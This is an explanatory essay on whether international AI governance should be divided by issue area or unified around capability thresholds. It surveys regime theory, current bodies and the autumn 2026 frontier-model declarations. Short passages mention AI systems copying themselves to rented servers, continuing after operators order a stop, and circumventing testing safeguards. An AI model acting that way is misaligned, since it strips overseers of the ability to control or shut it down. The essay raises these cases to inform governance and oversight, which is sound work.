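# Should AI Governance Be Divided by Issue Area or Unified Around Capability Level?

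## What does it mean to divide AI governance by issue or unify it by capability?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and institutions through which governments, and sometimes companies, try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is national, but a growing part is international because the firms that train large models operate across borders and their products affect people in many countries. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory that counted 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and 166 by international organisations.

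International AI governance could follow two broad designs. Under the first, officials in each existing policy field handle the AI problems in that field, so aviation officials deal with AI in aircraft, arms-control diplomats with AI in weapons, and labour officials with AI at work. Under the second, a single authority oversees any AI system above a certain capability level, whatever its intended use. In practice, that means frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability level of their time.

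### The vocabulary

Political scientists who study cooperation between states usually start with the regime. Stephen Krasner's *Structural causes and regime consequences* (1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in one issue area. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) uses the nuclear non-proliferation regime as an example. Its principle is that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, and its central norm is that members should not contribute to that spread. Rules are more specific than norms and easier to change, and procedures are the ways members apply and alter the rules. A regime is broader than an organisation. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, is one organisation within the non-proliferation regime.

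An issue area is a subject that states treat as one field of policy. Keohane identified issue areas by how governments behave, grouping issues together if governments negotiate about them together, through the same or closely coordinated bureaucracies. By that test, the boundaries can change. Fifty years before he wrote, "oceans" was not an issue area, because governments dealt separately with the questions now grouped under that name. In the 1960s, trade in cotton textiles had its own international regime, which did not cover synthetic fibres, though nothing about cotton itself required that separation.

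A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that an institution has received in law or from its members. It affects how the institution judges issues as well as which issues it covers. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, pointed out that two organisations with the same member states can interpret the same rule differently if one has an economic mandate, employs economists and regularly deals with industry, while the other has an environmental mandate and works with civil society groups.

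Fragmentation means that several bodies govern one subject and differ in scope, membership or rules. *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues, 2009) uses the term neutrally and treats it as a matter of degree, since every arrangement is fragmented to some extent. A subject would be fully unified if all the relevant countries were covered by the same framework, took part in the same decisions and accepted the same core commitments. The paper found almost no such cases. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties at the time, lacked the United States and Somalia.

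Centralisation is the degree to which governance of a subject lies under one umbrella institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) placed trade near the centralised end of the scale, because of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the environment far towards the decentralised end. The choice is therefore more a question of how much to concentrate governance than of whether to have one institution or many.

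A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor coined the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) to describe the rules on who may own seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. They found those rules in at least five clusters of international agreements, including the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Governments had negotiated the clusters in different places and with different participants, and a decision in one forum did not automatically override a decision in another. A court or legislature can usually settle such a conflict within a country, but states often have no agreed way to settle one between them. Tallberg and colleagues concluded that AI governance already fits this description, with many parallel initiatives and no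 institution acting as core regulator.

### Two choices inside one question

"Divide by issue or unify by capability" bundles together two decisions that a government could take separately. One is how many institutions share the work. The other is what triggers an institution's authority over an AI system. The trigger can be a use or a harm: an airline installs the system in a cockpit, or somebody commits fraud with it. Or the trigger can be what the system is able to do, before anyone has put it to any use. Rules of the latter sort make up a capability-indexed regime, and the level of measured ability at which extra duties begin is a capability threshold. (How regulators set thresholds, and why many of them count training computation instead, is a subject of its own.)

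Tallberg and colleagues similarly classify regulation as horizontal if it covers several policy areas and vertical if it covers one, and they treat centralisation as a separate dimension. Horizontal regulation is not necessarily based on capability, though. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is horizontal, but its principles apply equally to weak and powerful systems.

Crossing the number of institutions with the trigger gives four combinations.

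| | A use or harm triggers authority | A capability level triggers authority |
|---|---|---|
| Many institutions | Separate agencies and treaties for aviation, shipping, labour and weapons | EU and Californian laws on frontier models, each with its own enforcer |
| One institution | A single world body for high-risk uses of AI | An IAEA-like agency for every model above a threshold |

AI governance is now roughly divided by issue among many bodies. Cihon and colleagues listed work on AI at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the International Labour Organization, as well as talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm.

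A single body with an issue trigger has been proposed but not created. Cihon and colleagues suggested that a central institution could take on a subset of linked, high-risk applications: AI-enabled cyberwarfare, lethal autonomous weapons, other advanced military applications, and "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence is a level of ability rather than a use, so this proposal combines the two triggers. They also mentioned a body that would govern large-scale computing resources, which is closer to regulation by capability.

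The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 show how a capability trigger can be combined with many regulators. Both put extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties, and California's attorney general independently enforces SB 53's. Developers have to keep up with all such laws at once. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks, draws on "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions".

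The best-known proposal for one body with a capability trigger is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Companies and open-source projects would work freely below the threshold, and the agency would deal only with existential risk, leaving matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. In September 2026 a group of governments moved some way towards this idea. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president, leaders warned that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, leaders and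 ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China had signed when Stanciuc reported it.

How many institutions should govern AI and whether capability should trigger their rules are separate questions, and they depend on different evidence. If world bodies are slow, that is a reason not to rely on a single institution, but it isn't a reason to reject capability triggers. If nobody can measure capability well, capability thresholds will be as much of a problem for fifty national regulators as for one global agency. Someone can reasonably support capability rules without a world agency to run them, or a world agency that doesn't use capability rules.

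### One model under both designs

Suppose a company releases a single general-purpose model. A biologist could use it to design a more dangerous pathogen, a hacker to find flaws in widely used software, and an army to pick targets. The model can also carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. The leaders behind the September 2026 call said part of this was already happening, as capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

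Under an issue-based division, responsibility for the pathogen falls to the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and to the health and police authorities of the country where the biologist works. If people fall ill, the World Health Organization also has a role. Responsibility for the software flaws falls to national cybersecurity agencies and the police, and to the parties to cybercrime treaties if the intruder is abroad. Responsibility is less clear if the intruder is a foreign army. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare.

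Military targeting falls under the laws of war, which bind an army whatever tools it uses. It may also fall under the talks on autonomous weapons, though a model that only recommends targets to an officer may not count as an autonomous weapon.

Autonomous action is hard to assign to an existing issue area. Aviation and road-traffic bodies can deal with aircraft and cars that steer themselves, but a model that copies itself to a rented server, or keeps working after its operators tell it to stop, is not a vehicle and need not be a weapon. The concern is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A risk falls into a mandate gap when no institution has both the duty and the power to address it. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues identified high-level machine intelligence as a problem that international law did not clearly cover.

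If a single authority regulated AI by capability, the company would deal with that authority first, before any biologist, hacker or army could use the model. The agency that OpenAI proposed could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a company deploys a model and set security requirements. The authority would examine the model's abilities in biology, hacking, targeting and autonomous action together, so nobody would have to decide whether autonomous action belongs to health, policing or defence.

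A capability regulator would have no authority over work in biology laboratories or military orders to fire, so the older bodies would keep most of their work. It would also not cover models below its threshold, and a small model built only for biology might be weak by any general measure and still help someone make a pathogen. Issue bodies mostly act late, when a use or a harm brings the matter within their mandate, while a capability regulator has to judge early what people might do with a system they have not yet used.

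The choice arises because a general-purpose AI model can be used across many issue areas, while existing institutions have narrower mandates. Existing regimes could cover AI when it was a component of a familiar product. Tallberg and colleagues give the example of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which states amended in 2015 to add provisions on autonomous vehicles. But a developer trains a general-purpose model once, and thousands of customers then decide how to use it. Cihon and colleagues noted that many of the organisations now active on AI were not set up to deal with it, have differing memberships and lack effective means of enforcement. They also noted that some policy levers, such as rules on computing power or data, would affect almost every use at once. Such rules are a poor fit for an institution whose mandate covers only aircraft or disease.

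The fact that AI is general-purpose doesn't settle whether to govern it by issue or by capability. Tallberg and colleagues report that some researchers see AI that automates work as not radically different from the steam engine or electricity. Governments have handled many of the dangers of those technologies sector by sector. The case for rules triggered by capability is stronger if some abilities are dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them. Autonomy is the most plausible example. Pathogen design and hacking are more like the earlier technologies, since someone usually has to choose to use the ability before it causes harm.

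### Is AI a single policy field?

Critics of a unified regime object that AI is a collection of disparate technologies whose risks differ by application and industry, so nobody can regulate it coherently as one thing. On the problem of definition, Tallberg and colleagues wrote that AI "escapes easy definition" and reported complaints that an EU expert group's definition covered both too many technologies and too few.

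Cihon and colleagues called the objection important but not entirely convincing, because environment and energy are also hard to define. Nobody can say exactly where a natural system ends, yet countries have environment and energy ministries. The problem of definition also hasn't played much part in debates about whether to centralise those fields.

The reply succeeds against the claim that a field needs clear boundaries before anyone can govern it. Narrow issues have unclear boundaries too. The states discussing lethal autonomous weapons struggled for years to agree on what such a weapon is, and by 2022 they had only a preliminary working definition. Keohane's account of issue areas also supports the reply. If an issue area is whatever governments negotiate about as one subject, then AI can become a single issue area because governments treat it as one, as the oceans did.

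The comparison with an environment ministry works less well against the other half of the objection, that the risks differ. A ministry is a national institution with a government above it. International environmental governance is far from unified, and Cihon and colleagues used it as their example of decentralisation. Biermann and colleagues called the environment a policy domain, a broad field that contains narrower issue areas such as climate change and biological diversity, and put the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force at more than 700. By that analogy, AI could be a real field of policy and still end up with dozens of separate regimes.

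A capability-indexed regime avoids part of the dispute because its designers do not have to define AI. They have to decide which models are powerful enough to matter, a smaller and more uniform class, though not necessarily one that is easier to measure. Governments have begun to discuss that class separately. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of those risks alone.

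## Which international bodies and agreements cover advanced AI today?

No single treaty governs advanced AI. As of December 2026, states deal with it through agencies that encountered AI in their own fields, general principles for all AI, and declarations on frontier models that governments signed in the autumn. The table sorts the main bodies and agreements by what brings an AI system within their scope and whether they impose legal obligations.

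| Body or agreement | What brings AI within its scope | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | No. States have yet to choose a legal form |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Use in civil aviation | Yes, unless a member notifies a difference |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Use on merchant ships | Its conventions do. Its code for autonomous ships is to start as voluntary |
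| World Health Organization (WHO) guidance | Use in health care | No |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standards | Use in communications and related technology | Only where a country writes them into law |
| OECD principles and UNESCO recommendation | Any AI system | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it |
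| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Any non-military AI | No |
| Network of AI evaluation institutes | Advanced models | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese proposal) | Any AI | The proposal leaves this open |
| Call for Control and Paris Declaration | Frontier models | No |
| US-China incident channel | A serious AI incident | A political commitment only |

### Bodies that start from a use

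States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years, and have given the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The definition depends on what the weapon does, regardless of how capable its software is, so it could cover a simple munition that homes in on radar signals but not a frontier model with no weapon attached.

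In November 2026 the treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva for a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

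The large arms producers disagreed. The US favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover such weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Since the parties decide by consensus, any one of these countries could block the proposal.

Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes how the wording changed in the final days of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was still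 a mandate to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and delegates had dropped both by half past three. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and delegates will decide whether it is binding only after they have drafted it.

This goes slightly further than the experts' previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (CCW, 2025). Some delegations proposed returning to that wording during the conference. The experts can now draft the instrument itself, but its legal nature is still undecided. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting, called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate, JURIST reported. Frederico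 Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador, said that "diplomats are very slow," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The failure of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons is weak evidence against dividing AI governance by issue, because it came from the consensus rule and the interests of states that build these weapons. Those states would each have the same veto in a capability regime if they joined it and kept that rule. The failure does show that a forum with a clear subject and a majority for action isn't enough to produce rules.

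The UN's specialised agencies have more established powers over narrower fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. Under its founding treaty, a standard, including any that covers AI, applies to every member state that has not notified ICAO that its own practices differ.

The International Maritime Organization sets rules for merchant shipping, and its members have been writing a code for ships that sail with little or no crew. Under the timetable they agreed in 2025, a voluntary code comes first and a mandatory one takes effect in 2032. Binding rules for one use of AI can therefore take until the next decade, even where the subject is familiar and an agency has clear authority.

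The WHO has come closest to dealing with general-purpose models. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which accept several kinds of input such as text and images, contains more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and health-care providers. But the guidance concerns the models' use in clinics, research and public health, and the WHO does not penalize developers who ignore it. The ITU, which sets technical standards for telecommunications, also works on AI standards. These are voluntary unless a government makes them law.

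### Principles and panels for all AI

Other international instruments cover many uses of AI but set no capability level. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. More than 40 governments adhere to them, including the United States, but China itself does not. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation covers more countries, including China. Both set out fairness, transparency, safety and human oversight as goals for governments to promote, and each government decides how.

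The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further and wrote a binding treaty, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply most directly to public authorities and companies acting for them, and each government chooses how to address the risks from other private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It would therefore affect a company training a frontier model for the open market mainly through the measures that company's own government chose.

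The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who summarise existing research for governments every year and can issue shorter briefs in between. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers talk but cannot adopt rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, from economic effects to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also said that by the time there is clear evidence to base regulation on, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable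 AI would not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The first Global Dialogue discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

The AI Panel's advantage over the UN's climate panel is speed. The climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. The AI Panel works to a yearly schedule without that government control. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance, while richer ones fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel should set its procedures.

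Excluding military matters made a single forum easier for states to accept. But it means the Panel can study only the civilian uses of a general-purpose model, whereas a regime based on capability would cover its military uses too.

The article's writer, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He wrote that UN entities fight over mandates and lobby governments to strengthen their own at the expense of others, because donors are giving less money. Governments then refused to hand the Panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office alone and drew on a working group of many agencies instead. This is one insider's account, but it describes how agencies with overlapping tasks have reasons to defend their territory as well as to cooperate, a drawback of division that a list of mandates would not reveal.

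The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body that works most directly on capability. It links government institutes that test advanced models. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises to make results comparable across countries. An international capability threshold would need such shared measurements, but the network does not set thresholds or regulate companies.

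In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to align national rules and technical standards more closely. It would cover AI broadly, as the work of the OECD and UNESCO does, and give countries another forum to choose from.

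### The declarations of autumn 2026

When governments gathered for the UN General Assembly in September, leaders issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" a new international institution, a more tentative request than some of the coverage suggested. They did not propose a capability threshold, and the institution's task to "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a test method.

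The reported number of signatories varies by date. The text published by the Finnish president's office on 21 September carried names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc reported 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reported 22 on 24 September. The first list extended beyond Europe to include Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, alongside European countries such as Germany. It did not include France, Japan or the United Kingdom.

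Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, also summarised the rest of that week at the UN. On 22 September Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day the Security Council heard from the heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and from Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They asked for common standards for testing models, better disclosure of incidents, and more international cooperation than Trump had said he would accept.

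Trump objected to international authority over AI, but he still dealt with China directly. That same week he received Xi Jinping in Washington for a three-day summit. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

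Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel, or what each would tell the other. The channel may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but the two sides would use it only after the accident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then a "major military operation". A single drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second. The report relies on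 Bessent's interview and cites no joint text.

Joe Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet in 2026, the day after Bessent's interview, the US delegation in Geneva helped keep a commitment to binding rules out of the mandate on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration was apparently willing to accept some human involvement as a principle between two leaders while resisting a treaty that might define it.

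Between the two summits, President Emmanuel Macron convened another group of governments and AI companies in Paris, where they signed a common text on frontier models on 9 November. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration.

Sources disagree on who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc also listed Sakana AI, a Japanese company. China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

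Only five of the nine governments on the Dutch list had been on the first list for the September Call. Germany had signed in September but was not on the Paris list, while France and Britain were on the Paris list but had not signed in September. Within seven weeks, governments that broadly agreed about frontier models had produced two texts with different memberships.

The Paris text is more detailed than the Call. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore covers unreleased systems, which most use-based rules do not. All parties agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to publish their non-sensitive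 findings in a standard format.

Other promises are less firm. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Oversight stays with national authorities, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement was too weak. The declaration targets a class of powerful models but does not specify how powerful a model must be to qualify.

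The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies voluntarily committed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company was to set its own, so the commitment depends on capability but has no common threshold or regulator.

### Who can inspect a frontier model?

The leaders behind the September Call asked for verification, which suggests that no international body was already doing it, but the powers of the existing bodies are better evidence.

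ICAO and the IMO run audits, but their auditors examine how well a government supervises its airlines or ships, and they have no right to enter an AI laboratory. The CCW has no inspection body and does not cover unarmed models. Parties to the Council of Europe convention report to one another and arrange their own national oversight. The UN Panel works from existing research. The US-China channel is for communication, as far as the two governments have described it.

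Some members of the network of evaluation institutes do test frontier models, but their access comes from national law or from agreements with developers. Joining the network gives an institute no right to examine a foreign company's model. The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, so the testers did not need permission. A developer that has not released its best model could refuse to let the network test it.

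Two institutions have stronger powers. The Security Council could in principle order inspections, as it did for Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The European Commission, a regional regulator, can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it under the AI Act, but only if the developer places the model on the EU market.

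No worldwide body has a standing right to inspect a frontier model. Most of the bodies in the inventory either deal with AI in one field or give advice. Binding international rules on AI apply based on how a system is used or how it affects people's rights, while every text aimed at frontier models is voluntary. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the companies building such models are based, appeared on the published lists of signatories to the Call or the Paris Declaration.

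## What happens when several institutions govern the same problem?

Governments have only begun to build overlapping bodies for AI, but other fields have had them for decades. Political scientists have studied those fields, starting with the governance of plant genes, to learn how states behave in a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same problem.

### Seeds, patents and biodiversity

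For most of history, nobody owned plant genes. A botanist could take seeds or cuttings home from another country and breed from them, and governments rarely objected. Diplomats later called this rule common heritage. Raustiala and Victor traced how it gave way to ownership during the twentieth century.

Commercial breeders were the first to seek ownership, and in 1961 a group of mostly industrialised countries agreed to give them rights over the new varieties they developed. Genetic engineering made such rights more valuable in the 1970s, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on modified organisms. Developing countries, home to many of the wild plants that breeders used, now had to pay for seeds that foreign firms had bred partly from plants collected there for free. In 1983 those countries used their numbers in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to adopt a non-binding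 undertaking that called for free access to all plant genes, including those in commercial varieties.

Within a few years the same countries wanted ownership too. Their governments now believed that drug and seed companies would pay large sums to search tropical forests for useful genes, a hope that proved exaggerated. In 1991 FAO members declared that nations had sovereign rights over their plant genes. In 1992 governments put the same principle into the Convention on Biological Diversity and added a duty to share the benefits with the country that supplied the genes. Meanwhile, trade ministers were finishing TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It requires members to protect new plant varieties with patents or an equivalent system, but does not require anyone to share the benefits.

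Nearly all the same states took part in the negotiations over plant genes, but they sent different people to each. Environment ministries ran the biodiversity convention, agriculture ministries dominated the FAO, and trade negotiators and patent lawyers wrote TRIPS. By the 1990s more than a dozen intergovernmental committees were working on plant genes.

Without a hierarchy, the biodiversity convention and TRIPS have equal standing in international law. Lawyers have rules for conflicts between treaties, such as preferring the later or more specific one, but these are so vague that the answer often remains in dispute. In practice, TRIPS was much stronger, because WTO members could enforce it through a strong dispute settlement system, while environment ministers had little influence even at home. The texts from the FAO and the biodiversity convention had minimal effect on how genetic resources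 moved between countries.

Overlap also changed how negotiators wrote new rules. Negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had no earlier rules on those chemicals to work around, so they could set precise limits and dates. The TRIPS negotiators had to deal with several contradictory existing rules on plants and a deadline for the whole trade package. They let countries choose their own form of protection and promised to review the matter after four years. At the end of 2003, five years after the review was due, it had barely begun.

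Officials solved one conflict by trial and error. International research centres kept banks of crop seeds, and keeping these open to everyone clashed with the new sovereign rights. The centres tried to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but a modern crop can descend from dozens of strains, so nobody could work out what each country was owed. Staple crops also made little profit to share. After about a decade, states agreed on a new FAO treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Companies that sell products bred from the pool pay part of their profits into a fund for conservation and farmers.

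### How states and institutions use overlap

The seed case is an example of forum shopping, in which states choose the institution most likely to give them the result they want. American drug, entertainment and other companies wanted stronger intellectual property rules abroad. Developing countries argued that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, was the right place to discuss them. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger rules. A developing country that wanted that access had to accept the patent rules along with the rest of the trade agreement.

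Regime shifting is a slower strategy, in which a state moves rule-making to another field, where officials have different aims, hoping to change the law over many years. According to Helfer's *Regime Shifting*, after developing countries accepted TRIPS, they and their allies took intellectual property into the regimes for biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. There they questioned the existing patent rules and produced new principles, which reopened a bargain that had seemed settled.

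States sometimes deliberately write a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor named strategic inconsistency. It relies on lawyers and diplomats regarding a contradiction between treaties as a fault that someone has to fix. Supporters of benefit-sharing put language into the biodiversity convention that could subordinate patents to environmental protection and development, contrary to TRIPS. This put the conflict on the agenda of later talks, but it also contributed to the US decision not to ratify the convention.

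The tactic can fail completely. After the FAO's 1983 undertaking, industrialised countries kept collecting wild plants freely and refused open access to the varieties they had bred. States can also defend themselves with a savings clause, which says that new rules do not override older ones. They fought hard over such a clause in the late 1990s while negotiating a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms. Lawyers still disagreed afterwards about whether these clauses work.

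Overlapping institutions can also settle into separate roles. Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A Theory of Emerging Order within Institutional Complexes*, argue that competition leads institutions to adapt and divide the work. Governments that belong to two bodies gain little from a permanent clash between them, so they have reason to let each do what it does best. Schmidtke and Hofmann (2026), in *Governing in Complexity*, give the example of patents on medicines, where the WTO enforces the trade rules, WIPO gives countries technical help, and the WHO draws attention to the effects on public health.

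Competition among institutions distributes work that at least two of them want to do. It won't assign a task that none of them wants, so a field can have many overlapping institutions and still have a mandate gap.

Orchestration is a more deliberate way to coordinate. Kenneth Abbott and other political scientists use the term for cases where one body steers others that it cannot command. The orchestrator finds organisations that share its aim and gives them political backing, guidance or money. Those organisations then act under their own powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20, an informal group of large economies, steered the work of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system, and the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks. Schmidtke and Hofmann judged the resulting policies timely and ambitious, and attributed this partly to a strong consensus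 among powerful states.

Held and Young's account of the G20 is less favourable. *Governance Fragmentation*, a research review by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, reports Held and Young's finding that the G20's agreements did not last. The G20 had no administration or enforcement powers of its own, so it passed its plans to the established financial institutions, where all countries take part. Those plans rarely won full support there and often ended as diluted reforms. Both accounts may be right, because orchestration seems to work when the organisations that receive a plan already agree with it. Such agreement was more likely among bank regulators than in a body whose whole membership had to consent.

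### Three kinds of fragmentation

Counting the institutions that govern a problem is not enough to tell whether they cooperate or fight. In 2009, Biermann and colleagues proposed sorting fields into three categories based on how closely the institutions are connected, whether their basic norms conflict, and whether the main states support the same institutions.

| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
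|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | A core, with the others loosely tied to it | Largely unrelated institutions |
| Basic norms | Form one set | Do not openly conflict | Conflict |
| Main states | Support the same institutions | Some stay outside the core but still cooperate | Support different institutions |
| Example | Ozone layer | Climate change, as of 2009 | Plant genetic resources |

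The ozone agreements count as fragmented because each amendment to the Montreal Protocol adds new chemicals and applies only to the states that ratify it. Biermann and colleagues compared the resulting groups of states to concentric circles, with the most states in the outermost one. But every amendment operates under the same convention, and no important institution competes with it. Plant genetic resources are a case of severe fragmentation because the biodiversity convention and TRIPS had different aims and the main states disagreed about which to support.

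Institutions that govern the same problem often agree on some matters and conflict on others. *Governance Fragmentation* describes a study of forest policy in which institutions agreed on the vague norm of sustainability but conflicted over concrete matters, such as the role of civil society. A researcher who compared only the opening principles of the forest agreements would classify them as less conflicting than a researcher who compared their working rules would.

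The typology is more useful for describing a field than for predicting how well its institutions will perform. One sign of conflictive fragmentation is major states supporting rival institutions. If cooperation then fails, the cause could be the number of institutions or the disagreement that led states to create them. A fair test needs to compare fields with similar levels of disagreement among states but different numbers of institutions.

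### Whom does overlap favour?

Some researchers think overlap mainly serves powerful states. *Governance Fragmentation* summarises a 2007 argument by Benvenisti and Downs that such states "maintain and even actively promote fragmentation". With many small institutions, a powerful state can break or remake one set of rules without damaging the whole system or being held accountable. Weaker states need large coalitions to bargain with a powerful one, which they cannot form in bilateral deals or in small clubs that exclude them.

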